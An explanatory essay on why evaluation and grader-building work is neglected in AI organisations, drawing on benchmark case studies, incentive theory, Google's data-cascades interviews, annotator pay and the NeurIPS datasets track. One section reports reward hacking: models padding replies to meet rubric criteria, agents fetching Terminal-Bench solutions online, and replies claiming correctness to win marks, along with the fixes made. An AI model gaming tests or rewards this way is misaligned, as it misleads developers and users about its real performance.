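# Why evaluation and grader-building work is underfunded and undervalued in AI organisations

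## Evaluations, graders and the economics of paying for them

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, with a stated way of judging the result. Developers run evaluations to find out whether a new model is better than the last one and whether it is safe to release. Customers, researchers and governments use the results to compare products and to write rules. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets many people run the same test on many models. Every evaluation needs a grader, which is the person, program or AI model that decides whether an answer is good or how good it is.

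People who work on evaluation often complain that AI organisations neglect it. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) wrote that machine learning has a history of overlooking evaluation, and that the next generation of tests will need more money than anyone has yet invested. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research, Anthropic and several universities, so the complaint comes partly from inside the companies. But it was a position paper, and it supports its historical claim by citing one earlier work, without data on budgets or staff. Large sums have since gone to some kinds of evaluation, however, notably graders that are also used as training rewards.

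### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation consists of tasks, conditions, a grader and an analysis. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, each task is a conversation that ends where the assistant has to reply. The conditions are how the model is run, such as its instructions, its tools and how long it may reason before answering. The grader checks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote. The analysis combines thousands of these results into a score.

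Each part of an evaluation can change the result. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (Heo, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for a range of models on HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult cases, with and without a reasoning phase. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with downloadable weights, rose from 26.72 to 35.64 points out of 100 when it reasoned first, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell slightly, from 38.59 to 36.14. The analysis matters just as much. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company's engineers, gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task. It has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row and a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. A report could honestly give either number, but the lower one is more relevant to a customer who needs the agent to succeed every time.

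### Exact checks, experts and AI judges

The cheapest grader is a program that checks for something definite. It may compare an answer with a stored one, run a test suite on a piece of code, or check a database for a flight booking. Such checks are fast and consistent, but they can reject a right answer in an unexpected form. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher looked into the failures and found, among other faults, that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions), the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not separate the effects of the two changes, so it is unclear how much of the 53-point gain came from fixing the grader.

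Human experts can recognise a good answer that nobody anticipated, but they are slow and expensive, they disagree with one another, and the order in which they see the answers can sway them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) attributes this order bias to AI graders as well. An AI model working from a rubric (a written list of criteria) can read any quantity of free text at moderate cost, but its verdicts vary from run to run, and nobody knows how far to trust them until someone has compared them with expert verdicts.

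Serious graders tend to mix all three. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, built a test of whether a project's maintainers would accept AI-written code. Programs check that the code works and that the tests the agent wrote for it fail on the old, broken version. An AI judge assesses qualities such as readability. Maintainers wrote the criteria and decided which were grounds for refusal. Before release, each task's author had to try to pass with a bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then write an unusual but valid one to see whether the grader wrongly failed it. This is the vendor's own account, and it reports that maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks. That comes to at least 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person, not counting the reviewers' time.

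### The HealthBench grader, from criteria to repair

Each criterion in HealthBench has a weight, which can be negative. An AI model reads the reply and marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of all the positive weights. In an invented example, the three criteria are that the reply tells the user to call an ambulance (+5), asks how long the pain has lasted (+3) and recommends an unsafe dose (−4). A reply that meets only the first and third scores (5 − 4) / 8, or 12.5%.

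*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. OpenAI's original grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. F1 combines precision and recall. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the grader's "met" marks that the physicians also gave, and recall is the share of the physicians' "met" marks that the grader also gave. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", a grader that marked everything "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

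A figure of 0.709 looks better when compared with how often doctors agree with each other. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, and agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between pairs of physicians and between the model and physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas could not explain most of this disagreement. Differences in how harsh or lenient individual physicians were accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, while neither the doctor nor the criterion explained 81.8%. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Better-written tasks would therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, since this factor explains about 3% of the variance.

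*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to publish the level of agreement from this comparison or explain why they didn't make one. This may be because many developers skip the comparison or don't report it.

Models can exploit rubric grading by writing longer replies, which tend to meet more criteria. Heo and colleagues compared two ways of using rubric grades as a training reward. In one run, the judge marked every criterion separately and the reward added up the marks. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall score. After 200 training steps, the separately marked model was ahead on HealthBench Hard, 56.19 to 50.50, but its replies were about twice as long. After a deduction for length, it scored 3.82 and the other model 31.94. Heo and colleagues switched to the single score. They cautiously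 suggest that a judge giving one overall score stops raising it when a further point no longer changes the general impression, while adding up separate marks rewards every point.

The deduction comes from HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's follow-up test. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system made of several AI agents, reports that the test deducts 2.94 points out of 100 per 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. If Heo and colleagues applied the same rate, a loss of 52 points means replies of roughly 20,000 characters, or several pages in answer to one message.

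Developers can optimise for a repaired grader too. *MDIA* added a length target to its system's instructions, and the average reply shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. At the published rate, that cuts the length deduction from 7.0 points to 2.3. This is hard to call cheating, because the instructions were to cut padding and keep drug doses and warning signs, which a clinician might well prefer. But part of the gain in score came from the developers reading the scoring formula.

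Other test builders face cruder exploits. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and its community found entries in which the agent had fetched solutions from the internet. Its *leaderboard integrity update* now requires a full record of every passing attempt and gives zero to any that used fetched solutions. *LifeVal* (2026), a test of consumer errands, has a second AI grader that checks only for hacking of the test environment. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes replies that won marks just by asserting that they were correct, which was fixed by requiring the judge to quote supporting text before giving credit. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its own test logs and found both leaked solutions and gamed graders. Repairs like Terminal-Bench's come after a benchmark's launch, so a budget that covers only construction doesn't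 pay for them.

### Three meanings of "undervalued"

People who say that AI organisations undervalue evaluation and grader-building may mean that the work gets too little money, that it has too little status, or that its results have too little influence on decisions. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

Evaluation's small share of spending is weak evidence that it is underfunded, because a good test may cost less than training a model. Stronger evidence would be tests that nobody funds even though their expected benefit exceeds their cost, or useful benchmarks that decay because nobody repairs them.

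Status shows up in pay grades, promotions, authorship, prizes and conference acceptances, and perhaps most clearly in which job strong candidates choose when they could take either kind. Work can be well funded and still have low status. For example, a company can spend millions on contractors who write test questions while none of its own employees can build a career on checking those questions.

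Influence is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence that a result changed a decision, such as by delaying a release or adding a safeguard. A score that a company publishes beside a release it would have made anyway is not evidence of influence. It would be strong evidence if a company set a threshold before the test and then obeyed it to its own disadvantage.

Weidinger and colleagues observe that static benchmarks already inform release criteria, marketing, procurement and public policy, but think they are a poor guide to how systems perform in real use. According to figures they cite, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations as of December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system. Some tests probably have more influence than they should, given how well they measure what their users say they measure, and a company that ignores a bad test is not undervaluing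 evaluation.

### A bonus on the measured task

An engineer might divide the week between raising a model's benchmark score, which is easy to measure, and checking whether the grader behind the score is right, which produces little that can be measured. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how incentive pay affects jobs that combine these two kinds of task. Its example is teachers. Critics feared that if teachers' pay depended on pupils' test scores, they would stop encouraging curiosity and teaching writing, and teach only the narrow skills in the exam.

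Pay in the model is a straight line:

w = αx + β, where x = m + ε

Here w is the wage, β the fixed salary and α the bonus per unit of measured output x. Measured output is the effort m on the measured task plus luck ε. The wage does not depend on u, the effort on the unmeasured task. The personal burden of effort, C(m + u), depends only on the total, so an hour is equally tiring on either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume, sensibly, that people do not mind working up to some number of hours.

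If α is zero, the engineer has no reason to prefer any split of those hours and will follow the manager's wishes. If α is above zero, moving an hour from u to m raises expected pay by α and takes no extra effort, and this holds for every hour until u reaches zero. Suppose an engineer is content to work 40 hours a week, and the manager wants 30 spent on the model and 10 on the grader. If the bonus is $20 for each hour's worth of measured progress, the engineer gives up $200 a week by working on the grader. The bonus also leads the engineer to work some overtime on the measured task, which raises the benchmark score and makes the scheme look successful.

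Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the unmeasured task is essential, in the sense that the job is worth nothing to the employer without it, the best contract of this form has no bonus at all. That is true even for a worker who does not mind risk. When the tasks compete only partly for the worker's effort, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is the rate at which work on one makes the other more burdensome. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The numerator is the employer's gain from more effort on the measured task minus the loss from less effort on the other. Most of the argument depends on the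 sign of C₁₂. If it is positive, the tasks compete and the bonus should shrink, possibly to zero. If it is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, so a bonus on the measured task increases effort on both.

The negative case is a real possibility in AI companies. A team that trains a model against a bad grader gets a bad model, as the 20,000-character replies suggest, and then has a strong reason to fix the grader. The theorem also doesn't fully account for the complaint, because it describes an employer who foresees the drain and pays a flat wage. It leads to neglect only if someone keeps rewarding visible scores anyway, whether investors, customers, conferences, or a manager who thinks the score captures the whole job.

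*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how such a reward could sustain itself in academic publishing. Authors choose between work designed for acceptance and riskier exploratory work, and reviewers choose between quick signals of merit and careful checking. Papers designed for acceptance take little effort to produce, so they add to the reviewing load and make quick review more attractive, which in turn increases the reward for writing such papers. Once both habits are common enough, no author or reviewer gains by abandoning them alone. The paper is purely theoretical, with illustrative numbers, and covers journals and conferences rather than companies, but it suggests why an employer who understood the problem might still be unable to fix it.

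One remedy inside a company is to split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Anthropic reports that dedicated evaluation teams, with product staff contributing most of the evaluation tasks, worked best of the arrangements it tried. A separate job protects time for evaluation work, but in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the strong bonus stays with the worker whose output is easy to measure. Splitting the job may therefore fix the shortage of time without changing the difference in rewards.

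### A test that ten companies need and none buys

The public-good argument applies even to a company that manages its staff perfectly. Suppose a test costs $2 million to build and is worth $0.5 million to each of ten companies. The total benefit is $5 million, so the test is worth building, but a company that built it alone would lose $1.5 million. Economists call something a public good when one user's benefit leaves no less for others and the builder cannot easily keep anyone out. A published benchmark roughly fits this definition.

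The companies could agree to share the cost, but the agreement would be fragile. If four companies split the bill, they would break even, and if five did, each would gain $100,000. The other five would then gain $500,000 each without paying, so every company would rather be among those that don't pay.

HealthBench doesn't fit this argument well. OpenAI paid for it and published it, and rivals such as the Chinese company Baichuan now report their scores on it. OpenAI may have needed the test anyway, or wanted the publicity, or wanted the field to work on medicine. A company for which the test is worth more than $2 million will build it whatever the others do, and this cannot be rare when there are only a handful of leading developers. Builders can also keep a test secret and control who uses it, which makes it closer to a product than to a public good. Cognition, for example, does not plan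 to release FrontierCode's tasks, because models might then train on them, but it offers to run the test for other developers.

However, users and governments also gain from a good public test, not only the ten companies. No company's accounts include their share of the benefit, so the shortfall is worse than the example implies. Weidinger and colleagues cite the US Food and Drug Administration, a central agency that could run food-poison experiments lasting several years, which scattered efforts could not have paid for.

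If the public-good account is right, we would expect companies to fund their private tests well and underfund shared ones, so a large internal evaluation team is not evidence against the account.

### A test that usually finds nothing

The remaining explanation is that a test can be worth buying and still look like a waste of money afterwards. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a $2 million test has a 10% chance of averting a $30 million mistake. Its expected value is 0.1 × $30 million, or $3 million, so it is worth buying. But nine times in ten, the company pays and the test averts nothing. A manager who commissions ten such independent tests has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of spending $20 million without averting a single mistake. Anthropic makes a milder version of this point about its own work, saying that the costs of evaluations are visible at the start, while the benefits build up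 later and are easy to miss.

The 10% is three probabilities multiplied together. These could be a 25% chance that the product has the fault, an 80% chance that the test finds it if so, and a 50% chance that the company acts on the finding. The same test would be worth $6 million if the company always acted and nothing if it never did, however good the grader. So an organisation that ignores its evaluations is consistent in declining to pay for them, and a low evaluation budget may be a symptom of their low influence.

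This explanation fits a single manager better than a large company. A developer that runs hundreds of tests a year will see dozens of them prove worthwhile, and its leadership can judge them as a group. Many evaluations are also useful in everyday work. Anthropic says that when a stronger model comes out, teams with good tests can upgrade in days, while teams without them face weeks of checking. The explanation works best for tests of rare and serious failures, where it also matters who would bear the $30 million loss. If $20 million would fall on users and only $10 million on the company, the test is worth $1 million to the company, which will not build it if it costs $2 million.

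## Google's interviews with 53 practitioners about data work

Data work means collecting, labelling, checking and documenting the data used to train and test AI models. Much of the evidence that AI organisations undervalue it comes from *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), an interview study at Google Research. The researchers asked people who build AI systems where their data came from, what had gone wrong with it and what kind of work advanced their careers. The title quotes a participant who worked on healthcare in India.

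The team held 53 remote, semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer has a list of topics but can follow up on the answers. The interviews took place between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each. Twenty-three participants worked in India or on Indian projects, 16 in the US, and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana or Uganda. More than half were at startups, and all worked on applications where a mistake could hurt someone, such as cancer diagnosis, loan decisions and landslide detection. The researchers sought out people with the relevant experience (purposive sampling) and recruited others whom participants suggested (snowball sampling).

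### Data cascades

Sambasivan and colleagues use the term "data cascade" for a series of compounding events in which a data problem causes damage later in a project and leaves the team with technical debt, the future work of fixing what it got wrong or skipped. In the interviews, 92% of participants reported at least one cascade and 45.3% reported two or more. Some teams threw away whole datasets or gave up on the project, and some systems, once deployed, harmed the people they were supposed to help.

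The study identifies four triggers. The table gives the share of participants who reported each.

| Trigger | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact with a messy physical world | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Too little expertise in the field of application | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Conflicting reward systems | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
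| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

A lack of expertise harmed a wildlife project in India. The team deployed a model to predict where poachers would strike, but patrollers disputed its predictions, and most past attacks turned out to be absent from the data. Poor documentation also caused losses. A robotics team in the US lost four months of medical data because collaborators had changed the data's format without understanding the context. An aquaculture team avoided a similar loss because its field notes were detailed enough to include the time of a lunch break.

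### Dust on the lens

In one cascade, models that detect eye disease in images failed when the images had small specks of dust on them. Sambasivan and colleagues describe this case only briefly and give no accuracy figures, but other participants' accounts make it fairly clear how such a failure develops.

A team that wants a high score collects its images in a controlled setting or gives the collectors strict specifications. It trains the model on most of the images and tests it on the rest. The test images are then as clean as the training images, so even an excellent score doesn't show how the model handles images from a clinic, where the lens picks up dust and fingerprints and nobody services the camera on time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model is right on 95% of clean images and 60% of dusty ones, and that 30% of the clinic's images are dusty. Its accuracy in the clinic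 is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60%, or 84.5%, but the team believes it is 95%.

Cascades of this type took up to two or three years to appear, almost always after deployment. A participant working on healthcare in West Africa said that a patient whom the model wrongly clears may go blind. A few teams had protected themselves by deliberately adding noisy images to the training data. Including some dusty images in the test set would have exposed the fault before any patient depended on the model, though it would not have fixed the model.

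### Who got the credit and who did the work

Participants said that working on models was the way to get ahead. A new model could lead to a publication, whose citations helped people get jobs and research residencies. Improvements to data were hard to track, so they brought little reward. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data collection and labelling, particularly in India and the African countries. Clients also expected "magic", and some practitioners responded by tuning a model to look good in a demonstration.

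The study's most quoted finding, that models bring more prestige than data work, has the fewest numbers behind it. Sambasivan and colleagues do not report how many participants said this. The 32.1% in the table covers a different problem, mostly friction between AI teams and the nurses, patrollers and farmers who collected data for them. Only two of the 16 US participants reported a cascade of that kind.

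AI teams often added data collection to the work of people who were already busy. A startup founder in India recalled a community health worker who earned 3,000 rupees a month whether or not her data was good, and who eventually stopped making the effort. Paying by the task did not reliably help, because some field workers then made up data. The flat wage in the multitask model works only when people have spare time, and a nurse with a full ward probably has none.

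Sambasivan and colleagues recommended that organisations count data collection, documentation and dataset repair towards promotion, as they already do for good software engineering, and that conferences treat research on data as mainstream. In *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (2021), a summary on Google's research site, Sambasivan reported that the work had led to new guidelines on data collection and evaluation in the company's PAIR Guidebook for AI developers and designers. She did not report any change to promotions.

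### Where data work is also evaluation

Lease and Paritosh (2022) point out in *Data Excellence for AI* that training data defines what a model should learn and test data is used to measure progress. People who prepare test data are therefore doing evaluation, whatever their job title.

Data work and evaluation work overlap most clearly in deciding what counts as the right answer. A participant who worked on credit and insurance in India estimated that 10–15% of insurers' past decisions on claims were wrong. If a test uses those decisions as its answers and 10% are wrong, a model that judges every claim correctly scores 90%, while a model that reproduces every decision, including the mistakes, scores 100%. Correcting those labels is the same job as repairing a grader. Training the people who label or rate examples is also evaluation work, and participants said that computer science courses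 had not taught them how to do it. Evaluation also involves finding representative cases, and one participant asked how a team could take 90% of its data from a single hospital and expect the model to work everywhere.

Other data work, such as servicing cameras or obtaining licences, has little to do with evaluation. Evaluation also includes tasks outside data work, such as choosing the conditions under which a model runs and deciding what score is good enough. Label errors also matter more in evaluation, because a model can learn well from a large training set with some bad labels, but every bad label in a test set directly affects the score. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) found practitioners setting different acceptance thresholds for training and validation data for similar reasons.

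Training data also differs from test data commercially, because improving it makes the product better, not just the company's knowledge of the product. A company could easily pay well for training data and neglect test data, so evidence about data work in general applies only partly to evaluation.

At companies that build language models, the same people often produce training data and evaluate models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, quotes Anthropic's description of its outside data workers, who choose which of a model's outputs they prefer, evaluate outputs against a range of criteria, and try to provoke unsafe behaviour. The first task produces training data, and the other two are evaluation.

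### How far the 92% can be stretched

The study shows convincingly that data cascades happen and how they happen. It is much weaker evidence of how common they are, and even weaker evidence that low status causes them.

Participants reported their own cascades, in interviews that asked directly about the downstream effects of data quality. The pandemic prevented the researchers from watching anyone work, and they had no comparison group. Perhaps just as many participants, 92%, would have reported a project damaged by bad code or a client's change of mind. A test of the causal claim would compare teams that reward data work with similar teams that don't. Sambasivan and colleagues say the teams with the fewest cascades checked their work at each step, stayed close to experts and kept clear documentation. But they give no figures, and those teams may also have had more money.

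Gopinath and colleagues offer a rival explanation that puts less weight on neglect. They interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026, with more than half of the sample in automotive and safety-critical AI. They found that data problems still spread from stage to stage, even in mature organisations. Once a model has been trained on defective data, it is hard to trace the resulting behaviour back to the data, and no single role owned the whole chain from source to model. Giving the data team more prestige also would not have fixed a gap that one participant described in a set of 10,000 recorded car crashes. The recording hardware does not survive the most severe crashes, so the data lacked the 10% of crashes that, by his estimate, account for 95% of fatal accidents.

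These practitioners had also begun to use models to check their labels. One team trained a model on its labelled data, ran it over the same data and treated an unusually large error as a sign that the label was wrong. This catches far more mistakes than people could, but if the labels have a systematic fault, the model will tend to learn it and show only small errors on those labels.

Applying the 2020 findings to today's AI companies also requires caution. In the Google study, 74% of participants had collected data from scratch, often on small budgets and in places with few digital records. Leading language model developers have a great deal of money and can buy labels from specialist firms. Sambasivan and colleagues expected similar problems throughout AI development, "in more or less amplified forms", but they had not studied this. The difficulty of tracking improvements to data probably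 does carry over, since money does not remove it.

### Pay after 2021

The finding about pay still holds for ordinary annotators and raters, but no longer for many experts. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn from training AI, reports an average of $111 an hour at Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor's own compilation of salary data gives an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers, and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. The experts mostly do evaluation work, writing problems that a model can't solve and then correcting its answers.

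Advertised rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects offers from the platforms' public job boards. On 4 December 2026, for roles open to US residents, the median offer for red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) and other safety work was $90 an hour. In law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. People may earn less than advertised or wait unpaid between tasks.

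*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers from April to July 2025. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay for that time. The median wage was $15 an hour. The respondents included people who rate search results or evaluate language models, and 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. Of those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. If so, some of the ratings that developers use to train and judge their models come from people without the training or time to get them right. The union found respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with grievances, so the percentages are a rough guide at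 best.

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 data workers in Kenya, who had earned an average of around $200 in the previous month. Most earned at least the legal minimum for similar jobs, but only two in ten of the men and none of the women reached the survey's estimate of what a self-employed worker needs to live on.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, describes some teams that revised annotators' pay, offered them mental health support or improved their contact with engineers. It does not suggest that these practices are the norm.

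### Standing after 2021

High pay has not always brought status. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for work that ran over, and tripled the number of people competing for tasks. Lower down the pay scale, SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinationals, cites media reports that the Google contractor GlobalLogic fired people working on the Gemini models after they complained about pay and conditions. A Kenyan labeller with eight years' experience told WageIndicator that employers outside the industry did not recognise his skills.

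All of these people are contractors. None of these studies has the pay grades and promotion rates that would help show whether salaried evaluation staff at the leading developers have less standing than their colleagues who train models.

The closest evidence on employees comes from companies that build products on other firms' models. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 about how they evaluate such products. Ten described having to lobby for resources and legitimacy. This may reflect low status, but most teams in most companies lobby for resources, and the interviews did not cover whether the model builders had an easier time. Internal testers disliked the work, which one participant called "actually quite boring".

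Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements. One asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if its score was bad, and nobody answered. Another said that when findings arrived late, the team released the product anyway and never invested in fixing the known faults. The cause was partly indifference and partly the tests themselves. A product of this kind combines a model with instructions, a search system and many settings, so a score of 4.6 out of ten does not show which to change.

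## The NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where other researchers review complete papers and reject most of them. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the largest. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), its main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions that year, or 24.52%. A conference paper is usually the final publication in machine learning, whereas in many sciences a conference talk counts for little and a journal article follows. Universities and companies look at candidates' conference papers when they hire, and participants in Google's interviews about data work also linked papers to jobs. A doctoral student who spends two years on work that reviewers seldom accept is therefore taking a serious career risk.

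NeurIPS used to give almost no credit for building datasets. Vanschoren and Yeung report in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that fewer than five accepted papers a year focused on a new dataset, and about ten more systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. They blamed weak incentives and, in part, reviewing guidelines that suited algorithms better than data. Their counts don't show how often reviewers rejected such papers, because researchers who expected a rejection may never have submitted one. In 2021 the conference opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks.

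### Why reviewers struggled with benchmark papers

Researchers can usually make a simple case for accepting a paper on a new algorithm by reporting a higher score than any earlier method on a well-known dataset, and reviewers can see the comparison in a table. Vanschoren and Yeung wrote that a record score on one of a handful of popular datasets helped a paper get accepted, while tests on less familiar real-world data were harder to publish.

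A new benchmark has no earlier score to beat, and its value depends on what other people later do with it. Reviewers also have trouble telling good benchmarks apart. The track's chairs explain in NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) that a dataset is less often "technically incorrect" than an algorithm, so review scores tend to be higher and closer together than in the main track. Suppose 100 papers compete for 25 places and 40 of them share the top average. Choosing among those 40 then depends on someone's opinion of which datasets matter more. The chairs consider such opinions highly subjective, since a dataset that fills a gap in a small field may be worth as much as one on a problem that hundreds of people study.

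The usual reviewing procedure also suited datasets poorly. In double-blind review, reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, but they can often tell when the dataset is on a public website. They also need to check how it was collected, whether it is biased and whether it will stay available, which algorithm papers don't usually require.

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI*, describes why researchers might use an existing benchmark rather than collect new data. The example is super-resolution, a standard image-processing problem in which the task is to recover a sharp image from a coarse one. For many benchmarks, researchers make the coarse images by shrinking sharp ones on a computer. A student can download such a dataset, change one block of a neural network and quickly have a full table of results. Studying how a real camera loses detail takes sensors,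 knowledge of optics and new data, and it may end in a negative result. Qiu calls the quicker route a rational response to short publication cycles and visible rankings. The evidence is thin, since Qiu relies on reasoning about one field and on informal conversations that are not presented as a survey. But the difference in effort is hard to doubt, given the hours that went into FrontierCode.

### Growth from 484 submissions to 1,995

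*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung) reported that the track received 484 submissions in its first year and accepted 174, or 36%. Submissions rose to 987 in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. By 2024 the acceptance rate had fallen to 25.3%, close to the main track's 25.8%. The track accepted about 460 papers that year, roughly 30 times as many papers of this kind as NeurIPS used to accept each year.

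Some of these authors would probably have published the same work elsewhere, and the whole conference grew over the same period. NeurIPS therefore gives far more credit for benchmarks and datasets than it used to, but the figures don't measure how much additional work that credit produced. The track is still small, and in 2025 it received about one submission for every eleven in the main track.

### The main track's rules, and a survey

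The track largely set its own standards in its early years. In 2025 its chairs recruited reviewers together with the main track and adopted most of its procedures, including a new scoring system and measures against late or careless reviews. Because the scores were bunched together, they also asked senior area chairs, who each oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers, to rank their papers. Senior area chairs had to describe in detail the merits of any paper that scored below the track's average of 4.25.

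The track also began requiring authors to put each dataset in a lasting public repository and supply a Croissant file, a machine-readable description of the dataset. Reviewers received an automated report based on this file, showing whether the links worked and which details were missing.

NeurIPS then ran an anonymous survey, which 851 authors and 155 reviewers answered. Of the authors, 58% agreed that the new requirements had led to fairer or more thorough reviews, 15% saw little effect, and 25% thought review quality needed to improve. This last group complained that reviewers took little part in discussion after authors replied, relied on AI-generated feedback, and valued methodological novelty over real-world impact.

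The complaint about novelty is striking because NeurIPS created the track partly to get away from the preference for new methods. But 25% of 851 is about 213 people, and NeurIPS does not report how many of them raised this point. It also does not separate accepted authors from rejected ones, who have more reason to find fault with reviewers. The survey shows that some reviewers still preferred new methods, but not whether this affected many decisions.

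Eleven percent of the 155 reviewers who answered the survey had judged the paper without looking at the dataset. These respondents were about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers, and the true share is probably higher because people who answer a voluntary survey are likely to be more conscientious than the rest. A reviewer who reads only the paper can judge whether the scoring rule makes sense, but will not notice if a tenth of the stored answers are wrong.

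### Evaluation as an object of study

For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. The track now defines evaluation as any process, tool or resource for making claims about how an AI system performs, including benchmarks, user studies, audits and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A paper may study an existing test instead of proposing one, for example by showing that a benchmark has saturated, that an earlier result fails to reproduce, or that two reasonable scoring methods lead to different conclusions. A submission does not have to introduce a new model or, in the organisers' words, "beat a baseline".

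The HealthBench Hard result, in which a deduction for long replies changed which model was ahead, fits this scope. Under the older convention, it would have looked like a contribution only if it came with a new training method. In its 2026 instructions, NeurIPS tells reviewers that exposing a failure or offering new insight into existing methods is as valuable as a new method. For papers on metrics, a new way of framing the problem is enough of a contribution.

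Other rules became stricter. A large dataset is not enough, and authors must also explain what claims about AI systems the data can support. In its call for papers, NeurIPS made double-blind review the default, whereas the 2021 track had required reviewers to know the authors' names. Anyone submitting a reusable tool must include working code with the paper. NeurIPS also banned the track's reviewers from using language models, although the main track was letting some reviewers use them as an experiment.

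It is not yet clear whether reviewers followed the new instructions, and those who valued novelty in 2025 may well have continued to do so. Decisions were due on 24 September 2026, but the October 2026 NeurIPS newsletter contains no submission or acceptance figures for the track. The most useful figure would be the acceptance rate for audits and negative results compared with the rate for new benchmarks.

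### Equal selection and unequal standing

Employers may take a separate track as a sign that the work is second class. They had some reason to in 2021, when NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* track had its own proceedings, but its papers have appeared in the main proceedings since 2022. NeurIPS (2026) has assured authors that this is still the case and that they will present their work alongside main-track papers.

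The matching acceptance rates are weaker evidence of equal standing than they look, because an acceptance rate depends on who submits as well as on how high the bar is. If the average submission to the main track is better, accepting a quarter of each pool means a lower bar for datasets. The chairs wrote in 2025 that they wanted to "elevate the quality" of the track's submissions to the main conference's standards, which suggests they saw a gap or knew other people did.

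A direct test would compare job candidates whose records were similar except for the track they published in. Without such a test, a rough calculation still helps. Even if every employer counted each of the 460 papers from 2024 as half a main-track paper, authors would get credit for the equivalent of 230 papers, against about 15 a year before the track existed. The gain is smaller than that because some of them could have published elsewhere. But an author with a good benchmark and nowhere else to send it is surely better off with a slightly discounted NeurIPS paper than with none.

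The possible effect on the main track is more worrying. NeurIPS expects the wider scope to attract evaluation papers that researchers used to submit to the main track. If main-track reviewers come to see evaluation as another committee's job, they may ask fewer hard questions about how researchers tested a new model. Main-track papers are the great majority of the conference and the source of most of its claims about progress.

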